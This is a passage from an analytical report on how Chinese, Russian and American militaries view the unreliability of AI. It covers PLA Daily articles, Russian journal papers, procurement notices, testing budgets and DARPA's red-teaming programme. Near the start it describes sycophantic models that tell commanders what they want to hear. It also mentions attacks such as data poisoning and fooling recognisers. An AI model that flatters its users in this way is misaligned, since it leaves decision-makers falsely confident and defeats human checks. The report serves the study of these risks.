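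(0.6 × 0.98) ÷ (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 62%.

If he mistakes the second model for the first, he will be 87% confident in the plan when he should be only 62% confident. He has learned almost nothing from the model, but he feels that he has consulted an independent adviser.

Sycophancy is a serious problem for the newspaper's usual remedy, which is to leave the final decision to a human commander. This protects against a machine's error only if the commander is likely to notice it. A sycophantic model makes the errors its user is least likely to notice, and it leaves the commander more confident in the final decision than before.

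The June article called for action to prevent sycophancy from harming PLA operations. A later *PLA Daily* essay, published on 8 December, gives more concrete advice about the related problem of deferring to algorithms. In *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan (2026) write that some commanders easily come to depend on algorithms and may even hand them life-and-death decisions. They want commanders to check intelligence against other sources and to act as the last "gate" before a decision. They also say people should take back control immediately if a system's instructions conflict with the design of the operation.

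Checking against other sources should help with sycophancy, provided the sources are independent and the commander doesn't put the same leading question to another chatbot. The rule about taking back control would not help much, because a sycophantic model's advice rarely conflicts with what the commander already intends. Changing the model would address the problem more directly. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary of work by the researcher Jonathan Kwik in the Netherlands, recommends both better design and better training for users.

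Kwik's work appeared ten months before the *PLA Daily* warning, so the Chinese article may reflect foreign research more than any failure inside the PLA. Liu's report mentions no Chinese incident. The *PLA Daily* article is still good evidence that the PLA thinks its members should be warned about the fault. According to Defense One (2025), the newspaper had already raised the human side of the problem in April 2025, in an article that said commanders could come to depend on technology.

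### The call to adopt AI faster

On 23 April 2026, less than seven weeks before the sycophancy article, *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to integrate AI more quickly. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military, PLA Daily says* that the commentary described AI-driven warfare as at a "turning point" and rapid change as "inevitable". It cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as evidence, calling it the first to use AI throughout operations, from intelligence analysis to assessing the results. At the start of April, Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) had already noted an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime AI.

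The commentary recommends AI for uses including early warning, supply, cyber defence and munitions. It also calls for software that simulates battles, generates several plans and compares them numerically. According to Liu, it includes the principle of "human-in-the-loop" for crewed and uncrewed systems that fight together. Under Lim's rules, that phrase would probably be enough for the commentary, which calls for faster adoption, to count as an assertion of human authority.

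The two articles are mostly compatible, since a military can buy planning software quickly and still teach its officers to distrust flattering answers. *PLA Daily* regularly prints both attitudes close together. On 3 November 2026, *浅析AI赋能机理* described the study of how AI strengthens forces as key to gaining an advantage in battle. Two days later, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* warned that AI had not removed uncertainty from command but had embedded it in less visible forms at every step.

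The April commentary praises AI for responding to sudden threats within seconds, but a response that fast leaves a commander no time to compare sources or ask for alternatives. It also favours homing weapons that keep working under electronic interference. A human can decide whether to launch such a weapon, but cannot correct its choice of target if jamming then cuts the link. "Human-in-the-loop" could mean control over the launch alone or the ability to correct the target afterwards as well, and the commentary, as Liu reports it, does not specify which.

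Officers who have to choose between speed and checking will also consider who is asking for each. The warnings about sycophancy and dependence come from newspaper articles, while Xi himself called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI at a July 2026 study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership group.

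## Russian military and engineering journals

*Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*) is the journal of Russia's General Staff, which plans the country's military operations. Some of its contributors have a say in which weapons Russia develops, though their articles are not orders. In April 2021 it published an article on AI in future wars by V. M. Burenok, a reserve major general who was then president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He had earlier headed the defence ministry's 46th research institute, which studies how Russia should develop and buy weapons. Fink (2021) reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*. She considered serious Russian analysis of military AI scarce and Burenok's work an exception.

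### Machines that rewrite their own rules

Burenok complains of a "fashionable tendency" to call anything with a simple algorithm AI. He distinguishes automated systems, which follow rules written by people, from AI systems, which decide under serious uncertainty, from mixed and incomplete information, and can improve their own software when they meet a situation their programmers did not foresee. An air-defence computer that fires at anything above a set speed is automated. It would be AI if it detected that enemy drones had begun to fly slowly and changed the rule itself.

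Burenok's definition makes Russian and American texts harder to compare. The image recognisers that the Pentagon's testers examine meet only part of it, because they usually stop learning when they leave the developer and change only when engineers retrain them. A Russian author who warns about "AI" may therefore be thinking of a machine that changes in the field, while an American tester worries about one that does not adapt to new conditions.

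Burenok expects AI to be easier to build for weapons than for commanding troops, because a weapon has a narrower task. He argues that combat situations do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms for every case, and automation can only prepare information for the commander's decision. He is describing something close to distribution shift, though in terms of command rather than data.

He lists five problems that engineers in Russia and elsewhere had still to solve:

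1. putting political and military knowledge into a form in which a computer can use it to identify threats;
2. modelling accurately how people reason in combat;
3. conversation in ordinary language, including informal orders given when lives are at risk;
4. planning and controlling combat from many kinds of source, such as reconnaissance, maps and weather reports;
5. training systems and keeping them up to date while they work.

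All five are abilities that machines lacked in 2021. None concerns measuring how often a machine goes wrong, which is the main subject of the American manuals. Chatbots have since made the third problem much easier, but they also hallucinate, a problem his list does not include.

The fifth problem also fits badly with Burenok's conclusion. He warns that it is very risky for a designer to let any system, "even the most perfect", plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms. Yet by his definition, a system that cannot do this is hardly AI. According to Fink, Burenok calls for responsibility in creating such systems but does not explain how much self-modification would be acceptable.

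Burenok (2021) returned to the question later that year in *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, which lists eight legal and social problems. Four of them bear on reliability. Hackers could insert malicious programs. Electronic warfare, blast or shrapnel could upset a system's "mental stability". Nobody knows how to keep a self-improving system within permitted limits. And soldiers may stop learning their trade if machines do most of it, the same loss of skill described in the European white paper's drone-defence case. The concern about mental stability assumes a human-like AI, which Burenok admits does not exist. The worry is still sound in practice, because damage or jamming can cause distribution shift.

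His evidence is weaker than his list. He cites American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, including one on a wedding procession, to show that existing systems with elements of AI fail to protect civilians. But people flew those drones remotely and chose the targets, so he makes the same confusion he complained about a few months earlier. He gives no Russian examples. He also dismisses the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions without any mechanism. Citing a Russian news site, he counts four principles, but the Pentagon adopted five in February 2020. He leaves out reliability, which calls for testing throughout a system's life.

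### The operator who disagrees with the machine

Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer, wrote about self-changing software in *Military Thought* in August 2022. His article is one of three in *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022) by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy. Glukhov argues that a program which learns in service will eventually differ from the one its developer delivered, so the developer cannot answer for what it does and the operator cannot fully control a system whose rules he does not know. Test results go out of date in the same way, as they do when engineers retrain a model, although Glukhov does not make this point.

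Glukhov's most useful proposal is that the law should set out when an operator may reject an AI system's advice without facing consequences. Otherwise, he writes, the operator is reduced to "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon", pressing whichever button the system recommends.

Most research on automation bias treats it as a habit of mind, but Glukhov's worry points to an incentive that would make even an officer without that habit defer to software. An officer can blame the software if he follows its bad advice, but not if he overrules good advice. Even if he is 70% sure the software is wrong, he will follow its advice if overruling it correctly brings him no reward and overruling it wrongly ends his career. Training would not change that, though a legal rule might. This effect could not have shown up among the West Point cadets, because they risked nothing by disagreeing.

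Glukhov does not want a human to approve everything, because he thinks a delay in deciding can lead to defeat. He suggests that the law might let a system act alone against a missile or drone approaching a command post, and he asks for separate rules on offensive use.

Other Russian specialists worry more about the data. Gnatik (2024), in *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quotes two 2023 articles by Protasov, Shirmanov and Radomanov. Gnatik is a philosopher at RUDN University, a civilian institution in Moscow, so her article is evidence only of what these specialists wrote, not of what the armed forces think. In the first article, the three specialists call ambiguous interpretation of data the main problem with AI in automated command systems. These systems receive text, video, radar and sonar data together, and they can misread any information that lacks a fixed structure.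 For example, a program would have to determine whether an intercepted message about "guests arriving at six" refers to an assault or a dinner.

The second article, in *Military Thought*, is about deterrence. It warns that many small algorithmic faults could add up until deterrence fails because of AI alone. It also says that once attackers and defenders both rely on AI, their systems will interact in ways nobody expected. This is the problem of linked systems again, except that here two enemies have built the systems and neither can test them together.

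*Military Thought* also treats unreliability as something to exploit. In a June 2022 article, also in the CNA collection, Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov and two co-authors discuss a leading high-technology state, presumably the United States, that builds a complex system for commanding its troops and weapons. They write that a more complex system has more vulnerable elements, and that destroying or suppressing those elements will achieve the goal. A Russian article on how AI fails may therefore be about what to attack in an adversary's systems rather than weaknesses in Russia's own. Bresnick's rule for Chinese articles, that a recommendation reveals a perceived weakness at home, would be misleading here.

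Russian readers can also misjudge other countries' debates. Gnatik cites two Russian analysts, Izyumov and Kondratyuk, who say that American specialists are restrained about autonomous weapons while Chinese officers and leaders support AI unambiguously. The Chinese support they describe resembles the urgency in the Lancaster sample of Chinese articles, but their comparison leaves out the doubts that Bresnick found in dozens of others.

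### Four engineering papers and their authors

The engineering literature is more practical in tone. Three 2025 papers appeared in *Reliability and Quality of Complex Systems*, a journal from Penza. *The Artificial Intelligence Risks When Used in Sociotechnical Systems* (Mikheev, Prokofiev and Semochkina) proposes ways to control risk across a device's life. *Genesis of Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Their Implementation in Autonomous Systems* (Prokofiev) traces how the risks arise, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Issues of Reliability and Quality of Robotics* (Godunov, Shishkov and colleagues) deals with military robots. *Methodology for Assessing Risks of Artificial Intelligence Technologies Application* (Nikolaev and Abramov, 2025), published in a defence-technology journal, presents a method for scoring the risk of AI in military staff work.

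It would be easy to call all of these authors Russian military engineers, but their employers differ.

| Paper | Where the authors work | Documented military link |
|---|---|---|
| Mikheev and colleagues | All three at Penza State Technological University | None |
| Prokofiev | Penza State Technological University | None |
| Godunov and colleagues | Two at Penza State University, two at the Penza branch of the Military Academy of Logistics, one at Volga State Transport University | Two of the five authors |
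| Nikolaev and Abramov | Both at the Military University of Radio Electronics | Both authors |

Mikheev heads his university's department of information technologies and systems, and Prokofiev teaches in it. They use autonomous weapons as an example, which Prokofiev says he chose because the possible damage is greatest there. Any civilian engineer might give that reason, and publishing in the same journal as officers does not make them advisers to the army.

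The authors with military posts are not all engineers either. Nikolaev is a doctor of economics, and Abramov teaches in the foreign languages department.

### Controlling a weapon from design to battle damage

Mikheev and colleagues begin with accidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, and divide the causes into structural, organisational, technological, cultural and "epistemological" ones. The last kind arises when people's knowledge of a machine is partial, wrong or out of date. The cars had trouble perceiving objects and predicting where pedestrians would go. A rule in the software delayed their response by suppressing reactions to supposed dangers, and the designers had limited emergency braking. Managers concentrated on performance figures and ignored the staff who operated the cars. An accuracy score for the cars' vision would have revealed only the trouble with perceiving objects.

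The three engineers borrow a scheme for control over the whole life of a device from RAND, an American research organisation, which drew it up for autonomous weapons. Under this scheme, people exercise control at every stage, from the legal rules that apply before anyone designs the weapon to the assessment of damage after it strikes. Mikheev and colleagues derive five criteria from the scheme, which would work as follows for an attack drone.

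The designers set standards for reliability and predictability that the drone must meet before anyone declares it operational. Its users then keep collecting data and periodically check that it still meets the standards. An operator must be able to redirect or stop the drone in time, and to find out within an acceptable period why it made a critical decision. The designers limit the kinds of task it can perform. The operator sets a geographical boundary, and a drone that strays outside it can abandon the task and fly home.

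These requirements are sensible, and the American directive on autonomous weapons contains several like them. But the criteria include no numbers, and two of them depend on radio signals. Another article in the CNA collection, about countering drones, recommends using electronic warfare to suppress a drone's control and navigation channels. That would block the operator's stop command, and a drone that has lost its position may not detect that it has crossed the boundary. A standard written for war would have to specify what the drone does in these situations, which Mikheev and colleagues do not do.

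### Seven routes to disaster

Prokofiev describes seven ways autonomous weapons could lead to catastrophe. Some involve deliberate misuse, such as cheap swarms that kill on a large scale. Others involve unreliable machines, and these are more relevant to this report.

Prokofiev calls automation bias one of the most insidious "boring" risks. He warns that a more accurate system may make the bias worse, which agrees with the research that Kahn and colleagues cite.

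Another risk can arise without any faulty part. A swarm of drones misclassifies small movements in an enemy swarm as possibly hostile and takes up a slightly more defensive formation. The enemy swarm classifies the new formation as possibly hostile and responds in turn. Each reaction confirms the other swarm's classification, and the two can escalate to combat even though every drone has followed its program. Testing one swarm alone would not expose this risk.

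The last route is through publicity. A government that wants to look advanced may exaggerate how autonomous its weapons are. A rival that believes the claims then invests more in military AI and becomes more willing to hand decisions to machines. If Prokofiev is right, analysts who take boasts in the defence press at face value help cause the arms race they describe.

The paper is weak evidence of Russian perceptions, though, because Prokofiev's sources are nearly all Western, including RAND, the Swedish institute SIPRI and the charity Founders Pledge. He says that research in the field does not yet draw on much practical experience, and gives the secrecy of many projects as one reason for relying on surveys of experts.

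Prokofiev also misreports one of the surveys. He attributes RAND's figures to 29 specialists in military AI, but one of his charts shows 0.76% of respondents giving no answer, which would be less than one person out of 29. Mikheev and colleagues say RAND surveyed 2,500 people, which fits that figure much better. Prokofiev presents his charts as examples of concern, but in one of them 40% of respondents disagreed that autonomous weapons make more mistakes than people, while 31% agreed.

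Counting such papers would also be misleading because papers with similar wording can reach nearly opposite conclusions. The abstract by Godunov and colleagues follows the one by Mikheev and colleagues almost word for word in places. Both open with the claim that the use of such devices has created problems much harder than those of the earlier human-machine interface, and both use open reports on surveys of developers and users. But the civilian team looked for sources of risk, while the team with military members looked for advantages and concluded that AI makes military operations more accurate, faster and safer. A keyword search would count both simply as Russian papers on AI reliability.

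### Scoring the risk of AI in staff work

Of the four papers, Nikolaev and Abramov's offers the most complete method, which is for assessing AI that helps military headquarters collect and analyse information. In its five stages, the assessor works out how the system fits together, lists what could go wrong, chooses indicators, tests the system, and calculates a score.

In the first stage, the assessor divides the system into hardware, software, information and personnel. Including personnel is a strength, since many methods of this kind assess only the machine. In the second stage, the assessor uses a table of risk factors.

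| Part of the system | External factors | Internal factors |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Environment; physical attack by the enemy | Faults in design and manufacture |
| Software | Enemy action; conditions in the information environment | Program errors |
| Information | Enemy action; a sparse or uninformative flow of information | Errors in choosing training data |
| Personnel | Enemy action; emergencies | Staff errors; a shortage of capable people |

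Enemy action appears in every row of the table. Nikolaev and Abramov write that most threats to AI are the same as those to older information systems, and that the threats differ mainly in software and information. In older systems, the main dangers are errors in the algorithms and enemy interference with them. With AI, the dangers also include faults in the trained model and errors or distortions in the training data and incoming data. These categories cover poisoning, adversarial inputs and distribution shift, though Nikolaev and Abramov discuss none of these in detail.

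The testing stage calls for trials on a range or on real equipment, in conditions close to actual use. Testers count how often each threat makes the system fail. If a threat causes U failures in N trials, its probability is

p = U ÷ N.

Suppose a headquarters tests a program that summarises reconnaissance reports. In 100 trials, false reports planted by the enemy cause 10 failures and tampering with the model causes 20. The probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Nikolaev and Abramov assume that any one threat is enough to make the system fail, and then calculate the risk from enemy action by multiplying the probabilities:

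0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

This is a mistake. Multiplying gives the chance that both threats strike in the same trial. If either one is enough, and they occur independently, the right calculation is

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28.

The method gives a risk of 2% where the real figure is 28%, and the error grows as testers find more threats. If they discover a third threat with a probability of 10%, the calculated risk falls tenfold to 0.2%, while the real risk rises to about 35%.

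The next step is to combine external and internal risks into a reliability figure for each part of the system:

R = (1 − internal risk) × (1 − external risk).

This formula is correct because it multiplies the chances of avoiding failure. Doing the same one step earlier would have prevented the error. If program errors cause another 5 failures in the 100 trials, the software's reliability is 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93 by the published method and 0.95 × 0.72 ≈ 0.68 with the correction.

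The final score depends on how the four parts connect. If the system needs all of them, the assessor multiplies their reliabilities. If each of the other three parts has a reliability of 0.95, the program scores about 80% by the published method and 59% with the correction. A commander might accept a tool that works 80% of the time but refuse one that works 59% of the time.

Nikolaev and Abramov also give a formula for parts connected in parallel, where the system fails only if every part fails. For this program, it gives a score above 99.99%. The formula suits backups, such as two computers that can replace each other, but it makes no sense for these four parts, because a working computer cannot replace missing data or an absent analyst. Even for backups, the formula holds only if failures are independent, but one cyberattack could disable both computers.

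The method also does not account for the number of trials. A threat that causes no failures gets a probability of zero, however few trials were run, which the 3/n rule would not support.

Nikolaev and Abramov give no worked example or test data, and even a small example would have exposed the multiplication error. Probably nobody had applied the formulas to a real system before publication. The table of risk factors is therefore better evidence of perceived risks than the mathematics, since it lists what two teachers at a military university expect to go wrong. They want the score to help decide where using AI is rational, so an error that understates risk would bias those decisions towards adoption.

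### Tests, rules and battlefield experience

The two authors say that no in-depth studies of the question exist and that a common list of typical threats is still needed. Their bibliography includes Russian textbooks on software reliability, a Virginia Tech paper and a European Commission report, but no Russian military standard for testing AI. As researchers at a military university, they would probably have cited a public Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's testing manual if they had known of one.

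Russian testers may still have procedures that the open literature does not describe. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, notes that many of Russia's strategy documents on advanced military technology remain classified, and an article in an open journal could not cite a classified manual. Glukhov (2022) describes regulation of military AI as extremely weak, especially in open legal acts. He also mentions that developers work to government technical specifications, which might contain demanding tests.

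Published policy does not fill the gap. Russia's national code of ethics for AI covers only civilian use, according to Zysk. A decree of February 2024 updated the principles in the national AI strategy, which include explainability, but Glukhov had criticised the original strategy for dealing mainly with civil law. The defence ministry's 2022 "concept" on AI is not a substitute for a testing manual either, because a concept in Russian practice is a statement of policy.

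The other large gap is battlefield experience. Zysk reports that Vladimir Putin called for a wide range of AI-enabled drones after seeing how both sides used drones in Ukraine, and that improving Russian drones became an "urgent task" for the defence industry in 2023. The authorities gave no details of the lessons learned. Mikheev and colleagues, Prokofiev, and Nikolaev and Abramov all published in the third or fourth year of the full-scale war, but none of them uses a case from it. Secrecy is one likely reason. Another is that Russian law has punished "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022, so it is safer to cite the failure of an American car than that of a Russian drone.

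Russian officials speaking abroad have been more confident than contributors to *Military Thought*. In July 2022, a month before Glukhov's article appeared, Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that autonomous weapons can be more efficient than human operators and can reduce errors caused by fear, panic or prejudice. Zysk links Moscow's opposition to a binding treaty on such weapons partly to its fear of falling behind in the technological race.

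## What militaries buy, fund and cut

If military writers mean what they say about unreliable AI, and their institutions listen, some of those worries should show up in what the institutions buy. Spending is a useful but imperfect check on what they write, because militaries rarely explain their purchases publicly and keep the most sensitive ones secret.

### What the Chinese military asked companies for

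In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchase notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. All three work at CSET, and Bresnick is the researcher who read the 59 articles on barriers to military AI. The team used keywords and a language model to pick the notices out of a larger collection, and the model also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, covering command, communications, sensing, targeting and cyber operations, and consulted the Chinese text.

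The study uses "AI-related" loosely. The term covers virtual reality, data storage and smart manufacturing, and some of the notices about satellite orbits may involve no AI at all. The researchers chose not to count notices by task or technique, so the study can't show what share asked for any particular one. The notices have gone offline, and CSET withholds references to individual notices because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check the descriptions.

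The PLA asked for software that predicts social unrest from news and social media, a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, sonar recognition of submarines, and deepfake generators. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding and tracking targets. Budgets were often small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away.

Some requests closely match the worries in Chinese journals, and others are conspicuously missing.

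| Worry in the journals | Requests that Probasco and colleagues describe |
|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage fool sensors | Recognition of camouflaged people; help for missiles in telling targets from background clutter |
| Jamming cuts links to drones | Algorithms to counter jamming; networks for drone swarms |
| Too little usable data | Collection, storage and fusion of data from many sensors |
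| Nobody can explain or predict a model's output | No pattern reported |
| No settled way to test AI | Benchmark datasets for deepfake detectors, and little else |

A unit can address the first three worries by buying equipment. A contractor can deliver a better sensor in six months, but nobody sells a fully explainable neural network, so the gap in the fourth row may reflect what is available to buy as much as the PLA's priorities.

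Most of the performance requirements that Probasco and colleagues report are for surveillance equipment. The PLA wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and others that could identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy. It also asked for face recognition that resists spoofing. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one error in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without an error. A supplier could run that many trials on stored pictures, but could hardly do so at a real gate in conditions such as rain.

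The study describes no request for hidden test data, trials in unfamiliar conditions, or planning tools that show their reasoning. This is limited evidence of neglect, because the researchers were looking for capabilities, not test clauses, and the PLA may put detailed requirements in annexes or the final contract. Many notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which helps screen suppliers but gives the buyer little information about the product.

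The deadlines are more worrying, because a contractor with six months to build and deliver a ship recogniser cannot test it in both winter and summer seas. But Probasco and colleagues think many of the purchases were experiments, and that the PLA may have had low expectations of each one. Buying a cheap prototype is a reasonable way to find out whether a technology works, so these purchases don't prove that the PLA trusts it.

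Public notices leave out the most important purchases. The collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons, and the researchers left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. The PLA used the notices largely to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry, and it may set stricter terms for the state companies that build its missiles. The notices also don't show whether a product worked or whether any unit adopted it.

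### Research on deceiving and measuring AI

The United States funds dedicated work on some of these worries. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, runs a programme that pays people to attack military AI. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, argues that researchers have shown how to poison training data, fool recognition systems and steal models, but mostly in simulations or under well-controlled conditions. Because nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, DARPA calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown". The National Academies had made a similar complaint about laboratory attacks two years before the programme began.

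DARPA's SABER programme, announced in March 2025, will use a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team will work on autonomous ground and air systems that could be in service within one to three years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. Language models are out of scope, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The Pentagon's testing manual has a similar exclusion.

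A second programme, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), does cover generative models. It seeks mathematical guarantees of when a model will show an ability and when it won't. The agency argues that people now test AI with quizzes, and that a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. A guarantee would have to cover the rewordings too. For an intelligence chatbot, that might mean proving a limit on how often it misidentifies a cargo across all the ways an analyst could word the question.

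DARPA called for proposals in June 2024. Eighteen months later, Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced that the software company had won $3.7 million to build an evaluation method and test the results. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a conference talk on the programme's first year, programme manager Patrick Shafto describes a starting point with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

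These are individual contracts, and the full programmes cost more. They show that some officials worry enough about deception and measurement to pay for research. But the research takes years, and the Pentagon is buying AI without waiting for the results.

### The cut to the testing office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had issued the AI testing manual five months earlier. The office oversees the armed services' own tests, and it reports to both the secretary and Congress.

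The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by citing an internal review, which found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week, and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. The order does not mention AI.

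The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. The table's figures come from the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), except for the last row, which is the fourth row divided by the second.

| | Before the order | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts listed | 89 | 45 |
| Posts in the four warfare areas | 62 | 28 |
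| Posts in cyber assessment | 10 | 9 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per warfare-area post | 4.3 | 6.2 |

The staffing figures are for May 2025 and January 2026, and the programme counts are for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The number of posts fell to 30 in June 2025, then recovered to 45. Other accounts of the audit give a starting figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, so the appendix probably omits some. By the appendix's figures, each remaining post in the warfare areas covers about 45% more programmes than before, even though the office dropped a third of the programmes on its list. Staffing in cyber assessment, the unit closest to adversarial testing of AI, has almost fully recovered.

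GAO concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity for oversight but also streamlined some processes. Staff lost access to test data for about two months. Some now oversee weapons outside their expertise, and they told the auditors that this raises the risk of forces receiving weapons with undocumented faults. These staff know the work well but also have an interest in reversing the cuts. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lawmakers attribute the staff's warning to the auditors instead.

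The lawmakers' stronger complaint is that the Pentagon has never published the analysis behind the cuts or the promised savings. They also point out that the services can bypass the office by developing weapons through a faster procedure for prototypes. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such projects.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials thought the cut to the Pentagon's test office could speed up fielding but risked losing an independent check. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites sources who said the cut was made partly because the office planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project. If they are right, the cut had little to do with views about AI.

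The budget has since followed the staff. The table below compares money for the operational testing account with all research, development and testing, using the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). (The Department of War is the Pentagon's current name for itself.)

| Fiscal year | Operational testing account | All research, development and testing | Testing money per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
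| 2025, spent | $348.7 million | $143.3 billion | $2.43 |
| 2026, planned | $336.1 million | $210.4 billion | $1.60 |
| 2027, requested | $112.4 million | $343.7 billion | $0.33 |

The request for 2027 would cut the testing account by two-thirds and raise total development spending by 63%. The account pays mainly for independent central oversight, and the services fund most of their own tests elsewhere, so the table does not cover all testing. More than a third of the 2027 development total would need Congress's approval outside the usual annual process. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI and drones among the priorities the Pentagon wants to fund that way.

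*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office has also removed its annual reports from its website. The reports named particular weapons and their faults, so anyone who studies American military AI through public documents has lost a useful source.

### A strategy built on speed

In the AI strategy he released in January 2026, Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. The strategy also sets a goal of putting the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. A team that ran 20 trials a day would complete 600 in that time. If none failed, the results would support a failure rate below about 1 in 200, which may be acceptable for drafting a memo but not for choosing a target.

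The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) similarly describes its approach as "taking calculated risks" to deliver technology quickly. In 2025 the department moved the office under its research chief. Some analysts feared this would sideline it, but its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let it move much faster.

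*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Unlike the cut to the testing office, this shortage concerns AI specifically. In Britain, the officers responsible for AI also complained above all about a lack of qualified people, so the shortage may be due as much to a tight labour market as to indifference.

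### A supplier's view of autonomous weapons

The January strategy also called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, would not agree without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that supplying them for this would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

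Earlier the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had given Anthropic until the next day to agree to the Pentagon's terms. He wrote that the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. He did not claim that Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. The public dispute was about whether the company that built a model or the military using it should decide when it is good enough.

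Anthropic is well placed to judge its models' reliability because it sees more of their errors than any customer does. It also risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million by holding to its position, which makes its worry more believable than one expressed only in a journal. But the company's reputation rests partly on safety, so refusing had some commercial value. Amodei was also describing general-purpose models, so his judgment is weak evidence about a missile's image recogniser, which has a much narrower task.

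In response, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued. In June, the White House memorandum's warning about suppliers reflected the Pentagon's position.

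### Why buy what one distrusts?

One explanation is that buyers see the risk of failure and think falling behind would be worse. Suppose an officer believes a planning tool has a 20% chance of failing badly in a war, and scores the harm at 10. He also believes that without the tool there is a 50% chance his side will be too slow, and scores that harm at 6. The expected harm is

with the tool: 0.2 × 10 = 2; without it: 0.5 × 6 = 3.

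A buyer can distrust a tool and still have good reason to buy it. The January strategy makes this argument explicitly, as do the Chinese authors who fear that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up.

The same officer should still want to test the tool. If testing halves the chance of failure and the delay adds 0.5 in harm, the expected harm falls from 2 to 1.5. He would skip the test only if he thought it would find little or take too long. A military's testing budget therefore reveals more about how worried it is than its purchases do. A military that buys quickly but tests heavily probably believes its own warnings, while one that buys quickly and cuts testing either thinks the tests aren't worthwhile or is less worried than its manuals suggest. Hegseth's order claims that part of the office's work isn't worthwhile, but without published analysis nobody outside the Pentagon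 can judge whether he is right.

The people who write about failure may also not be the ones who decide what to buy. The American record supports this fairly well. The office that wrote the testing manual had no power to prevent its own reduction, and DARPA can fund research into deception without delaying purchases. Both explanations can be true. Hegseth's strategy ranks the risk of failure below delay, while the specialists who rank it higher work in offices that can advise or, at most, object.

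The evidence for China is thinner. The journals complain about sensors, data and jamming, and the PLA's requests cover the same problems. This suggests that authors and buyers share at least those worries, though both may be reading the same engineering literature. On explainability and testing, the public notices can't show whether buyers weighed the risk and accepted it or never heard the warnings. Follow-up contracts would be more informative. If a unit bought a second version of a target recogniser and added a test in fog, it would be reasonable to conclude that the first version had failed in fog and that the buyer had noticed.

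## Failures in trials and combat, and surveys of officers

A purchase or a budget cut can show that a military worries about a failure, but not whether the failure happens. Trials and accidents are better evidence of that, and surveys of officers record their views of AI directly. The best-documented cases are American.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

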